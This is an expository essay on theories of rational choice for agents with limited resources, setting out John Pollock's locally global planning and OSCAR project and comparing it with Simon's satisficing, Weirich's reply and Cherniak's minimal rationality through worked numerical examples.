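# John L. Pollock on rational agents with limited resources, compared with Simon, Cherniak and Russell

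## Pollock's theory of rational choice for agents with limited resources

John L. Pollock (1940–2009) was an American philosopher at the University of Arizona who worked on knowledge, probability and reasoning. He doubted that anyone could get a theory of rationality completely right without implementing it. His home page, *John L. Pollock*, gives the goal of his OSCAR project as "a general theory of rationality and its implementation in an artificial rational agent". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project*, he intended OSCAR to eventually be an artificial person.

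A resource-bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power. Theories of rational choice have mostly described agents without those limits, but several writers have tried to say what rationality requires of agents that have them. The economist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it. For the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, minimal rationality requires an agent to make some, but not all, of the inferences and choices that suit its beliefs and desires. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defends bounded optimality, which an agent achieves by running the program that does best on a given machine in a given class of environments. Pollock proposes locally global planning, in which an agent should keep making changes that raise the expected value of all its current plans taken together.

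### The classical rule, and the agent it fits

Pollock's target is classical decision theory, the body of work that runs from Frank Ramsey through John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage to Richard Jeffrey. Their formulations look very different, but Pollock, in *Against Optimality* (2006), takes them to share one prescription. An agent faces a set of alternative actions. It can divide what might happen into outcomes of which exactly one will occur, and it has a probability for each outcome given each action and a number, the utility, for how good each outcome would be. The expected value (EV) of an action A is then the sum, over all outcomes O, of utility multiplied by probability:

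EV(A) = Σ U(O) × prob(O/A)

A ticket that costs 2 and pays 10 with probability 0.3 has an expected value of 1. The rational action is an optimal one, meaning that no alternative has a higher expected value.

An agent could follow this rule exactly only if it could survey every course of action open to it. Pollock calls the standard for such an agent ideal rationality. Real rationality is the standard for agents with cognitive limits in a complicated world, and he does not think it is a diluted version of the ideal. This is partly because an agent that reasons about its surroundings in anything as rich as first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") will in general never finish drawing the relevant conclusions, however fast its processor. It has to act on the best plans it has found so far. In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), which sets out the theory at length, Pollock asks what he should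 do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations".

### From actions to plans

Pollock introduces resource limits late in his argument, however. His first objection to the classical rule is that it evaluates actions one at a time even though actions interact, and this objection would hold for an agent with unlimited time.

Sometimes actions interfere with one another. A delivery robot with a low battery may do best to recharge before it delivers a package. If it then chooses a cheap recharging station on the far side of town, where other errands will keep it all afternoon, it may do better to deliver first. In other cases, several actions together are worth more than the best single one. Pollock's example is an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver and owns a one-ton truck. The truck can carry both loads at once, at some risk to its springs. Pollock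 gives no figures, but suppose the gold is worth 100 at its destination and the silver 60, each trip costs 10, and overloading carries a 30 per cent chance of damage costing 100. Taking the gold alone has an expected value of 90, taking the silver alone 50, and taking both at once 160 − 10 − 30 = 120. The overloaded trip is the best single action, but an agent with time for two trips gets 90 + 50 = 140 by moving the loads separately, and it cannot discover this by ranking single actions.

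A plan is a group of actions considered as one object of choice. Pollock concludes that rational agents choose plans, and that an action is rational because a rationally chosen plan contains it. He expects researchers in automated planning to find this unsurprising, since they already evaluate plans. But they usually assume that classical decision theory justifies doing so, and Pollock holds that it does not, because an agent that evaluates plans will sometimes perform actions that the classical rule would reject if applied to each action separately. A defender of the classical rule could answer that "make two trips" is itself a long action and belongs among the alternatives. This keeps the wording of the rule but turns it into the claim that an agent should choose the plan with the highest expected value, which Pollock attacks next.

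### Why there is usually no best plan

Choosing a best plan requires a set of rivals to choose from. Unrelated plans are not rivals, because the agent can adopt both. But two plans can be rivals even when the agent could carry out both. Pollock imagines an office robot that must copy a document and take the copy to either of two offices. It could visit both, but one copy is enough. So he says that two plans compete weakly when merging them yields a plan worth less than at least one of them alone. The natural rule would then be to adopt a plan if and only if no weak competitor has a higher expected value.

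That rule might work for an agent with a single fixed problem, but the problems of a planetary rover, Pollock's standing example, change as it learns more. It may discover that sand of a certain colour is loose and bogs it down, or see a storm coming and acquire the goal of finding shelter. The rover cannot redo all its planning after each discovery, so it has to make local plans, each of limited scope and for a particular goal, and the rule fails for plans of this kind.

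Suppose the office robot's delivery of a copy is worth 10, and the trip subtracts 2 for office 1 or 3 for office 2. Delivering to office 1 is then worth 8 and delivering to office 2 is worth 7, so office 1 looks like the right choice. Now add an unrelated errand to the worse plan: after delivering to office 2, the robot recharges its battery, which is worth a further 5. This longer plan is worth 12, which is more than delivering to office 1, and the two plans still compete because the robot has no use for two deliveries. Under the rule, the robot therefore may not adopt the plan of going to office 1. It may not adopt the longer plan either, because delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 13, and adding some third errand to the office 2 plan will beat that in turn. Local plans can nearly always be extended in this way, so if rationality required a plan with no better rival, it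 would hardly ever be rational to adopt any plan.

Pollock has a good reply to the obvious objection that "office 2 and recharge" is illegitimate because it merely combines two unrelated plans. The two-trip plan for the gold and the silver also combines two unrelated plans, and it was the right answer. He also denies that the difficulty disappears for planners that represent the world as a set of states and compute an action for each. If such a planner treats one small problem at a time, enlarging the problem by admitting more sources of value or more possible actions can change which solution is best.

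Pollock calls a plan that prescribes what to do in every situation for the rest of the agent's existence a universal plan. Because it already covers everything, it can't be extended, and any two universal plans conflict, so comparing them by expected value makes sense. Savage considered the idea and gave it up because the world is too complex. Pollock illustrates this complexity with an agent that can register only 300 yes-or-no properties of its situation, far fewer than a person does. Such an agent can distinguish 2^300 situations, or about 10^90, compared with the estimate Pollock cites of 10^78 elementary particles in the universe. A universal plan has to specify the optimal action in each of those situations.

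The count of 2^300 situations shows that an agent cannot work through them one by one to find the best action in each. An agent could still have a plan that covers them all, since "recharge if the battery is low, otherwise carry on" assigns an action to every situation in one line. Pollock recognises this and allows that general descriptions might replace the list in a well-behaved world, but he calls it preposterous to suppose that a real agent could find an optimal universal plan even then. That is a plausible judgement about the world rather than a result of the count, and he exempts narrow machines such as a mail-delivery robot from it. He also describes a puzzle about greasy blocks that people solve at once but that none of the automated planners he surveyed could solve, which suggests that good planners do not work by covering all the cases.

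### The master plan

An agent in the real world therefore has to build local plans, and it cannot choose among them by their separate expected values. By the time of a workshop paper, *Locally Global Planning* (2000), Pollock had proposed that the agent instead evaluate its master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. A master plan is much smaller than a universal plan. Thirty local plans of ten steps each give a master plan of 300 prescriptions, whereas a universal plan for the same 300 conditions would need 2^300. Yet an agent can compare master plans by expected value, because a master plan includes everything the agent intends to do. The agent evaluates a local plan only by what it contributes to the master plan.

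Often an agent cannot improve the whole by simple addition. If a robot truck has a plan for buying fuel and finds a cheaper station, adding the new plan would send it to both, and it can fill its tank only once. So Pollock defines his measure for changes, where a change C may delete any number of local plans and add any number of others. Writing MΔC for the master plan M after the change, the marginal expected value of C is

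MEV(C,M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M)

and the principle of locally global planning says that it is rational for an agent to make the change if and only if this quantity is positive. An agent that follows the principle runs a loop:

1. Begin with an empty master plan.
2. Think of a change to it.
3. Try to compute the marginal expected value of the change.
4. If the value is positive, make the change; in either case go back to step 2.

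The office robot illustrates the procedure, using the figures above. It starts at 0 and happens to consider delivering to office 2 first, which adds 7. Recharging adds 5, for a total of 12. The robot then considers replacing office 2 with office 1, which gains 1, so it makes the switch. When it considers delivering to office 2 as well, the value is −3, so it leaves the master plan unchanged. The longer plans that made the search for a best local plan fail are now successive improvements to the master plan.

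The truck example shows why an agent must be able to make several changes to its plans at once. Suppose the agent has adopted the overloaded trip, worth 120. Adding a separate trip for the gold would lose 10, and cancelling the overloaded trip would lose the whole 120. The agent gains 20 only by making three changes together, one deletion and two additions. This combined change satisfies the principle, but the agent has to think of it before it can adopt it.

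The planning loop never terminates. Pollock calls the result an evolutionary planner rather than an optimizing one, and he does not require even the master plan to be optimal. There may be no optimal master plan, since more planning can keep producing better ones without limit, and an agent that had found one could not know that it had. The decision to adopt a plan is therefore always defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable now but may be withdrawn after new information or further reasoning. Pollock says that this approach resembles Simon's satisficing but is not the same.

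### Four assumptions about feasibility

So far this is a standard for judging changes. Whether a limited agent can live by it depends on how hard it is to find good changes and compute their value, and an agent that had to re-examine its whole life to plan a sandwich (Pollock's example) would be no better off than before. He rests the case on four assumptions, each of which he offers as defeasible:

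- The ordinary process of making rough local plans yields plans that normally have positive expected value.
- Ordinarily, the expected value of two merged plans is the sum of their separate expected values.
- Feasible reasoning will reveal the cases where the values do not add up.
- The agent can often repair such cases with small modifications, without planning again from scratch.

Pollock relies on goals to support the assumption about rough plans. An agent that works backwards from something valuable to the means of getting it, while considering the drawbacks of those means, will tend to produce plans worth having. The agent can also plan for a goal it does not have yet if it discounts the goal's value by the probability that the goal will arise. For example, a traveller in tiger country packs a gun before there is any tiger to escape from.

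Pollock defends additivity with two presumptions. Unless the agent has a reason to think otherwise, it may expect a further fact to leave a probability unchanged and the value of a state of affairs to stay the same whatever else is going on. To repair plans, he borrows from existing planners, which reorder steps or insert a new step to block a clash.

The weak point in Pollock's theory is detecting when plans interact. He describes what an algorithm would look for, namely some part of the master plan that alters a probability or a utility on which the new plan depends, but adds that it "remains to be seen whether it can be done efficiently". His case against choosing actions one at a time rests entirely on plans that interact, through a shared battery or a shared truck, while his case for feasibility requires such interactions to be exceptions that an agent can detect with little computation.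 These claims are compatible, since most pairs of plans may be independent while the few that interact matter a great deal. But whether this holds depends on the environment, and Pollock does not measure it.

### Weirich's reply

In a response to *Thinking about Acting*, the philosopher Paul Weirich accepts that cognitive limits are obstacles to optimal decisions, but he does not give up optimizing. He argues that an agent can optimize among its salient options, presumably the ones it is actually considering, and that this has the virtues of locally global planning without some of its drawbacks.

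The proposal answers part of Pollock's argument. Pollock complained that nothing fixes the set of rivals among which a plan is supposed to be best. Salience fixes one, and because the set is small and finite, it has a best member. Weirich's rule also settles a choice that the principle of locally global planning, by itself, leaves open. Suppose the robot has adopted the plan of going to office 1, worth 8, and thinks of two changes at the same time. It could add recharging, for a gain of 5, or switch to office 2 and recharge, for a gain of 4. Both gains are positive, so the principle, read literally, makes either change rational. An optimizer takes the larger gain. Pollock plainly would too, since he says elsewhere in the paper that the better of two candidate plans is the one that adds more to the master plan, but choosing on that basis is optimizing among the options at hand.

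Choosing the best salient option does not by itself solve the problem of extendable plans. If the salient options are local plans, each with its own expected value, and the robot happens to have thought of "office 1" and "office 2, then recharge", the second is the best salient option. The robot then goes to the wrong office because that plan includes recharging, which it could have done after visiting either office. To avoid this, Weirich's agent has to evaluate its options as changes to everything it already intends, which means using Pollock's measure. It also has to choose again whenever further thought produces new options, so it is back in a loop with no stopping point.

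The two theories differ little once they are spelled out this far. Weirich can keep the word "optimal" for the best option the agent has thought of, and Pollock can keep his claim that nothing is optimal among all possible plans, which is consistent with Weirich's proposal. They still differ slightly in practice, because comparing all the salient options takes more computation than accepting the first improvement and correcting it later. Neither rule determines which options the agent should think of, and that may be most of the problem for an agent short of time. Weirich does not endorse locally global planning, but he recommends that decision theorists adopt some of Pollock's ideas about settling for improvements where optimizing over all options is unrealistic.

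### The planner Pollock did not finish

In *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, Pollock states that his objective is a theory that can be implemented. According to the abstract of a National Science Foundation grant that supported the work, reproduced on Grantome, the project would produce a decision-theoretic planning system inside OSCAR. In 2006, however, Pollock wrote that he was "not yet ready to implement". He thought that building too early would obscure the theoretical problems, and that there were more of them than those he had just discussed. For example, an agent may be unable to perform an action it has chosen, or even to try. In the book, he replaces expected value with a modified measure to allow for this.

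Two years later Pollock had some of the parts. In *OSCAR: An Architecture for Generally Intelligent Agents*, presented at a conference in March 2008, he reported that the architecture had been running since the early 1990s, with a theorem prover and a general-purpose defeasible reasoner. He had also built a planner within it that worked backwards from goals and ignored probabilities and utilities. He called this planner "not particularly impressive" but said that it worked. He was now trying to design and implement the decision-theoretic planner.

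Pollock was putting much of his effort into probabilities. The usual kind of planner needs a complete set of them, which for 300 simple propositions again means about 10^90 numbers. His longer overview from about the same time, *OSCAR: A Cognitive Architecture for Intelligent Agents*, describes a method for filling the gaps with defeasible estimates. Suppose a patient's symptoms give a 0.6 probability of a disease, a positive result on one test would raise it to 0.8, and a positive result on another would raise it to 0.75. The probability calculus allows any value for a patient who tests positive on both, but Pollock's formula gives 0.89. (He prints 0.923, which the formula gives for a starting probability of 0.5.) Code for these estimates existed, and Pollock's *Publications* page offers it for download, but the planner that was to use them did not yet exist. In the same overview, Pollock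 says that a question about how OSCAR should order its own tasks must wait until there is a suitable decision-theoretic planning system to put into it.

Pollock died on 29 September 2009. The archive's list of *'Unpublished' Works (some now published) and Unfinished Works* (2013) includes papers from 2008 and 2009 on defeasible reasoning and on estimating probabilities, but nothing on a decision-theoretic planner. A list of papers is weak evidence about software, but together with what he wrote in 2008, it suggests that he never completed the planner, and that the assumption that detecting clashes between plans takes little computation was never tested in the way he intended.

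## Simon's satisficing and why Pollock said his view was different

Herbert Simon stopped requiring rational choosers to find the best option half a century before Pollock did. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing "economic man", who calculates everything, with a chooser who has only the information and computing capacity of real organisms. He found no evidence that people carry out the calculations of classical decision theory when a choice is at all complex. He mainly wanted a theory of how people and organisations decide, but he also hoped it would suggest ways to design and use computers for problems too large to solve exactly.

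### How a satisficer chooses

Simon's main simplification is to give outcomes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the aspiration level as the boundary between them. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon did not yet have a name for this. He introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022).

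One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 both count as satisfactory, although any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon replies that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must answer the first before seeing the next. Also, if extra money matters less and less above a certain point, a two-valued scale loses little. The scheme also helps when an option has several features. A person comparing jobs can set separate aspiration levels for salary, climate and prestige, without putting them all on a single scale as an expected-value calculation requires.

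Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of search. A satisficing chess player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies, without checking whether another move is better. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. There are about 10^24 legal sequences of sixteen further moves, eight by each side, but he had to examine fewer than 100.

Over a series of choices, the aspiration level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it does not. Lowering the level makes it likely that the agent will eventually find something acceptable, and raising it reduces the number of options that qualify. An agent can also respond to failure by looking for options it had not considered. In Simon's terms, an agent is more persistent the more it widens its search instead of lowering its standard. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*,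 adds that the level reflects what the agent expects to be attainable. He says satisficers settle for "good enough" because they are unable to find the best, not because they like having less.

*From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) places this idea within a more general distinction. Simon calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals in the given circumstances, however the agent arrived at it, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. A standard algorithm can compute the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements, so an adviser can prescribe that diet. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through many cities is in a different position, because a shortest route exists but no computer can find it by enumeration once there are more than a few cities. Simon concludes that a theory of rationality for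 such problems should recommend efficient ways of finding good solutions.

Locally global planning is a theory of procedural rationality in this sense, although Pollock does not use the term in his comparison. He judges an agent by the changes it makes to its plans, given the reasoning it has done. But the travelling salesman cannot find the best route, whereas Pollock thinks that there is usually no best plan for an agent with open-ended plans.

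### The footnote and the two petrol stations

In a footnote to *Against Optimality*, Pollock grants that his locally global planning is "reminiscent" of Simon's satisficing, but he names two differences. A satisficer rejects any plan whose expected value falls below a threshold, while Pollock's agent defeasibly accepts any plan worth more than the null plan of doing nothing. Pollock's agent also replaces an accepted plan when a better one turns up, whereas satisficing, he writes, "would have us remain content with the original".

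The example of the robot truck that finds a cheaper petrol station shows both points if we assign values to the truck's plans. Pollock gives no values, so these are only illustrative. Plan A, buying fuel at the first station, is worth 6. Plan B, buying it at the station the truck learns about later, is worth 9. Doing nothing is worth 0, and the truck has no other plans.

A satisficing truck with an aspiration level of 5 accepts A and stops looking. It does not switch when it learns about B, because A is still satisfactory. With an aspiration level of 7, it rejects A, keeps looking and accepts B. But if it has to leave before it learns about B, it has no plan for buying fuel.

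Under Pollock's rule the truck adopts A at once, because A's expected value of 6 is more than 0. When it learns about B, it considers deleting A and adding B. This change has a marginal expected value of 9 − 6 = 3, so the truck makes it. If it has to leave early, it goes to the first station.

| | Truck learns of B in time | Truck has to leave first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer with a fixed level of 5 | 6 | 6 |
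| Satisficer with a fixed level of 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Pollock's rule | 9 | 6 |

Pollock's truck does at least as well as either satisficer in both columns, but the table leaves out the effort of continued search, which the first satisficer saves.

### Is the footnote fair to Simon?

Simon's paper offers some support for Pollock's second difference. Simon says that once a plan meets the requirement, there is no need to determine whether another would pay more, and that a chess player who finds a forced checkmate does not worry about finding a second one. But Simon is discussing here whether to look for something better. He does not say that an agent should refuse a better option it happens to come across. In his leading example the question hardly arises, since a seller who has accepted an offer has sold the house, whereas the truck has only adopted a plan and can still switch to another on the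 road.

The more serious omission is that Pollock treats the threshold as fixed. If the truck with a level of 7 lowers its level to 6 as the search continues, A becomes acceptable and the truck need not end up without fuel. This weakens the first difference. Whether a moving level also weakens the second depends on when it moves. If the truck with a level of 5 found A so easily that it raised its level to 7 before setting out, A would no longer be satisfactory and the truck would switch to B. Simon, however, describes the level as changing from one choice to the next. On that reading, the truck still buys its fuel at the first station today and is more demanding next time. So Pollock is right about a single choice, but the two views differ less over a long series of similar choices.

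Simon's later view may have been closer to Pollock's. Artinger and colleagues report, citing earlier work by Gigerenzer, that Simon came to think that "best so far" summarized satisficing better than "good enough". A truck following that rule would switch to B on learning about it. They also describe an experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin in which participants had to work out each option's value from a set of positive and negative numbers and show which option they currently preferred. The participants moved from worse options to better ones, as Pollock recommends, and stopped when they found one that exceeded their aspiration level, as Simon's satisficer does.

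Pollock also describes satisficers as comparing *expected values* with a threshold. Under Simon's 1955 rule, however, an action passes only if every possible outcome is satisfactory. Suppose the first station is often closed, so plan A has a 60 per cent chance of yielding 10 and a 40 per cent chance of yielding nothing. Its expected value is 6. A satisficer who goes by expected value and has a threshold of 5 accepts the plan, but one who follows Simon's rule rejects it. Simon's rule is more cautious and doesn't use probabilities, which Pollock's agent needs. For an agent short of information, this difference may matter more than the two that Pollock names.

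### A threshold of zero?

Pollock's rule is nearly the same as satisficing with a threshold of zero and a search that never stops, provided that the threshold applies to changes to the master plan and not to individual plans. Plans A and B are both worth more than zero, so a truck that tested each plan separately would have no reason to prefer one to the other. A truck that tested changes to the master plan would prefer B, because switching from A to B is worth 3 and switching back is worth −3.

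Simon's terms can also describe this rule, although Pollock does not use them this way. The truck's aspiration level is always the value of what it already intends to do. At first it will accept anything worth more than 0, then anything worth more than 6, and, after adopting B, only something worth more than 9. Each success raises the level, and the search begins again. On this description, locally global planning is an extreme case of satisficing with a moving aspiration level.

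A satisficer can still hold out for a better offer, which Pollock's rule makes difficult. Suppose that a house is worth nothing to its owner unsold, that the owner has no other plans, and that the first offer is $12,000. Accepting it is better than doing nothing, so Pollock's principle, read literally, makes accepting rational, and the owner cannot revise a completed sale. The owner can avoid this result by first adopting a plan to wait for a higher offer, because accepting $12,000 would then mean giving up a plan that may be worth more. But the owner must estimate how likely higher offers are to know whether that plan is worth more. Simon's seller needs no such estimate and refuses the $12,000 because it is below the aspiration level. A demanding threshold is therefore useful when acceptance is final, whereas a truck that can change its plan until it reaches the pump loses little by accepting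 A provisionally.

### Where the threshold comes from

A threshold helps only if it is reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the example of a buyer whose standard is so low that the first car on the lot meets it. To set a better standard, the buyer has to decide which features matter, how much they matter and how likely a given car is to have them. This may be as hard as finding the best car, in which case satisficing saves no effort.

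Simon had considered the problem in the appendix to his 1955 paper, where he works out the best acceptance price for a house. Each day's best acceptance price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and using the best acceptance prices from the next day on, so the seller has to calculate backwards from the last day. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the seller has three days and that each day's highest offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the third day the seller takes whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average, so the acceptance price for the second day is $15,000. A seller who reaches the second day and uses that price can expect $16,000, which becomes the acceptance price for the first day. The whole policy has an expected value of about $16,667.

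Simon agrees that this calculation is hard, because the seller needs nearly complete information about the offers to expect on every later day. He says that a seller without that information does not attempt it. Instead, the seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts the price until an acceptable offer arrives, without calculating any probabilities.

This removes the threat of a regress, since the agent can have a threshold without solving an optimization problem, but it does not guarantee that the threshold will be good. In the example, a seller who holds out for $15,000 on the first two days can expect about $16,333, nearly as much as under the best policy. One who holds out for $19,000 on those days refuses every offer and can expect only $15,000, no more than by taking the first offer. A rough threshold is therefore enough here, but a seller who starts with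 a bad one has to adjust it soon enough to make a difference.

Artinger and colleagues cite a study of online used-car sales in which nearly all the dealers followed a procedure like Simon's. They set a high initial price and cut it after a fixed time, waiting less time in more densely populated areas with more competing dealers. The study shows that people can fit the procedure to local conditions without solving Simon's equations, though it does not show how close their prices are to the best ones.

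Defenders of optimization can redescribe satisficing as maximizing value, with the time and effort of thinking counted against it. Simon granted this, but held that there is still the practical task of devising a procedure the agent can carry out. Pollock's rule avoids the objection about thresholds more simply, because the agent's existing plans set the standard. But the agent has to estimate expected values, and it needs another way to decide when to stop looking.

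### What a designer gets from each

Simon gives the designer of an artificial agent a stopping rule, which is to search until an option meets every aspiration level. He describes heuristic search, in which a program uses rules of thumb to search selectively, as this kind of satisficing. He contrasts it with the algorithms of operations research, which find the exact optimum for a problem that has been simplified to suit them. The designer has to choose between a satisfactory answer to a fairly realistic problem and the best answer to a cruder one, and Simon thinks either may be preferable. Designers can also combine satisficing with optimizing. In machine learning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, they may maximize a classifier's accuracy while requiring only that its running time and false positive rate stay within set limits.

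Pollock gives the designer a process of revision with no built-in end. Once the planner first succeeds, it always has a plan to act on, but something else, such as a fuel gauge close to empty, has to set the deadline for acting. The rule for accepting changes also doesn't determine when the truck should stop comparing petrol stations and start planning its deliveries.

An aspiration level could do that job. Once its fuel plan was worth, say, 8, the truck would start planning for other goals, but it would still switch if it passed a cheaper station. The truck would use Simon's threshold to decide where to search and Pollock's rule to decide which plans to keep.

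## Cherniak's minimal rationality and Pollock's standards for real reasoners

Christopher Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asks how rational a creature must be to count as having beliefs and desires at all. Simon's house seller example and Pollock's truck example both assume an agent that already has beliefs and goals, and ask what it should do about them.

Cherniak approaches this through prediction. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", then watches the opponent run to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he assumed that the opponent wanted to save the photograph, believed that fire would destroy it, and would act accordingly.

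### Some, but not all

Such predictions are impossible if the requirement to "act accordingly" is too weak or too strict. It is too weak if people count as believing exactly the statements they would assent to. They might then draw no conclusions from their beliefs and ignore them when acting, so Holmes could predict only what they would say. The requirement is too strict if agents must take every "apparently appropriate" action, Cherniak's term for an action that, by the agent's own beliefs, would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. Under that standard, a single careless moment would prove that the opponent had no beliefs. No finite creature could meet it, even with the resources of the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe.

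Having ruled out "none" and "all", Cherniak is left with "some". An agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions. It must also avoid attempting too many inappropriate ones, because a creature that behaved at random would sooner or later do things that suited any beliefs whatever. Cherniak derives two further conditions:

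- **Inference:** the agent would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that are apparently useful to it.
- **Consistency:** if inconsistencies arose among its beliefs, the agent would eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of them.

Suppose a man who lives below a dam is said to believe that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. If he never concluded that the dam will break, or drew any other useful conclusion, these beliefs could not lead him to flee, and Cherniak would deny that he had them.

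The corresponding ideal is to draw every useful conclusion. In 1981 nobody knew whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, followed from the accepted axioms of arithmetic. Many people wanted to know, and the fact that they couldn't work it out did not show that they rejected the axioms. Economists sometimes treat perfect rationality as a harmless simplification, like the perfectly elastic spheres in the theory of gases. Cherniak thinks a better comparison is often phlogiston, a substance chemists once wrongly believed burning things gave off. He adds that even trying to meet the ideal would be irrational, because a finite creature has more urgent uses for its time.

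Cherniak treats consistency in the same way. The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anything could convince us that someone preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, all at once. Cherniak replies that people often do have inconsistent preferences, partly because they recall different beliefs in different situations and never consider the conflicting ones together.

### What a full consistency check would cost

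In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) calculates how much computation it takes to check a set of beliefs for consistency with a truth table. The table has one row for every way of making the basic propositions true or false, and the beliefs are consistent if they are all true in at least one row. Two independent propositions need 4 rows, ten need 1,024, and n need 2^n.

Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 3 × 10^23 rows a second. In 20 billion years, the figure he uses for the age of the universe, it would check fewer than 2 × 10^41 rows, but a table for 138 propositions has more than 3 × 10^41. Doubling the computer's speed would let it handle only one more proposition.

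The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar figure for 140 beliefs, about 1.4 × 10^42, but wrongly describes it as the number of pairs to compare. It is 2^140, the number of rows in the truth table. The 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs, which an ordinary computer could compare almost instantly. Comparing pairs would also miss some inconsistencies. For example, "it is raining", "if it rains, the dam will break" and "the dam will not break" are inconsistent together, although any two of them are consistent.

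The calculation covers only one method. Modern programs skip most rows of the truth table and can often handle thousands of propositions, though no known method is fast in every case. Cherniak's second argument, which does not depend on speed, relies on Church's 1936 theorem that no algorithm can decide for every statement of first-order logic whether it follows from given premises. A perfect logician would therefore have to do something that no computer can do in any amount of time.

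### Which inferences an agent can manage

If a reasoner need not be perfect to count as rational, something else must determine how good its reasoning has to be. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what could guide the choice of standard, and Cherniak's answer is the psychology of the particular reasoner. People who predict one another's behaviour already have a rough theory of feasible inferences, which tells them which inferences are easy and which are hard, and they expect others to make the easy ones more often.

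Memory also affects how difficult an inference is. Someone who has in mind both that they are playing the trumpet and that trumpet-playing annoys the landlord will almost certainly conclude that the landlord will be annoyed. If one of the two beliefs is in memory but not in mind, failure to draw the conclusion is much easier to understand. Cherniak therefore sets a stricter standard for beliefs that a person is currently considering than for the rest.

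Cherniak does not think that the same inferences are easy for every possible agent. According to the abstract of his companion paper, *Feasible Inferences* (1981), an agent must be able to make some inferences, but there is no particular inference it must be able to make. Simon Evnine disagrees in *The Universality of Logic*, arguing that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities. If he is right, a designer can include those abilities in any agent's specification without first studying that agent's psychology.

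### Appiah's worry

Kwame Anthony Appiah asked whether conditions as weak as Cherniak's are "sufficiently rich to characterize agency at all". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with an agent that removes a few inconsistencies, but only on Tuesdays. This agent meets the consistency condition but is plainly defective.

Cherniak can reply that his conditions are only necessary, so an agent that meets them may still fail to have beliefs for some other reason. This protects him from the counterexample but does not explain what is wrong with the agent. The theory of feasible inferences explains this better. On Wednesday the agent may have two plainly contradictory beliefs in mind, need to know which is true, and still keep both. For a human being that would be a serious failure, whatever the day. If it happened often, the agent's beliefs would no longer help anyone predict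 its actions.

The encyclopedia objects that Cherniak describes the memory of a typical human, so it is unclear whether Alice must make an inference that is obvious to her but to hardly anyone else. Cherniak has a separate and stricter standard, pragmatic rationality, which requires a person to make all and only the sound inferences that are feasible for that person and apparently useful. By this standard, Alice ought to make the inference. If she forgets to, she is less than fully rational but still has her beliefs.

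Cherniak's conditions are meant to describe the minimum rationality required of any believer. Appiah's worry would be fair if they were meant to describe good reasoning instead. The conditions are still vague, since Cherniak does not specify how many easy inferences an agent may miss. He accepts this but points out that vague warnings can be useful. For example, someone about to sit on an antique chair needs to hear at once that it is fragile, not how much weight it will bear.

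### Pollock's norms as know-how

Pollock's question is closer to Cherniak's stricter standard than to his minimal one, because Pollock wants to know which norms guide good reasoning. In his unfinished book *Rational Cognition*, he compares these norms to the rules of grammar. Competent speakers follow rules they may be unable to state, break them fairly often, and can usually recognise their mistakes. He argues that people similarly know how to reason, and that philosophers who test a theory against their intuitions are using this ability to notice mistakes.

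Pollock applies this to a well-known experiment in which people see four cards showing red, black, a spade and a diamond, and must say which to turn over to test whether all the red cards are diamonds. Most choose the red card and the diamond. They should choose the spade instead of the diamond, because a red back on the spade would refute the hypothesis, whereas the hypothesis allows diamonds to be red or black. Pollock points out that people see their mistake once someone explains it, and concludes that they knew how to solve the problem but failed to use what they knew. This may be too generous, since the explanation could have taught them something new.

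If norms describe know-how, people cannot have a norm that they are unable to follow. Pollock therefore rejects the requirement to believe every logical consequence of one's beliefs. He suggests instead that a rational agent should update its beliefs when it discovers new consequences. For the same reason, the classical rule of choosing the best of all possible actions cannot be a human norm.

Pollock's opening chapter does not mention Cherniak, who had already rejected the same requirement about logical consequences, so any comparison based on the chapter is the reader's own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens Pollock's count of possible plans to Cherniak's consistency check. The two are similar, and they share a limitation, because both count cases that a better method might not have to examine one by one.

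Cherniak and Pollock also both hold that a limited agent must begin with some reasoning habits that it has not reasoned its way to, since otherwise it would face a regress. Cherniak observes that an agent cannot use inference to choose every inference it makes, because it would also have to choose the inferences used for choosing. Much of the selection must therefore happen without reasoning, through habit or the effects of evolution. Pollock argues that nobody can reason by looking up norms as a naval officer looks up regulations, because applying a norm to a case already takes reasoning.

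Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, raises the objection that Pollock's theory ties rationality to the accidents of human psychology, which may include bad reasoning habits produced by evolution. He thinks Pollock can answer this because Pollock also asks, as an engineer would, what an agent needs to deal with its surroundings. That gives Pollock a way to criticise human habits instead of just describing them.

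### Justification and warrant

Pollock keeps ideal theories and takes many of them to describe warrant, his term for what an agent should believe if it could do all possible relevant reasoning. Justification depends only on the reasoning the agent has done so far.

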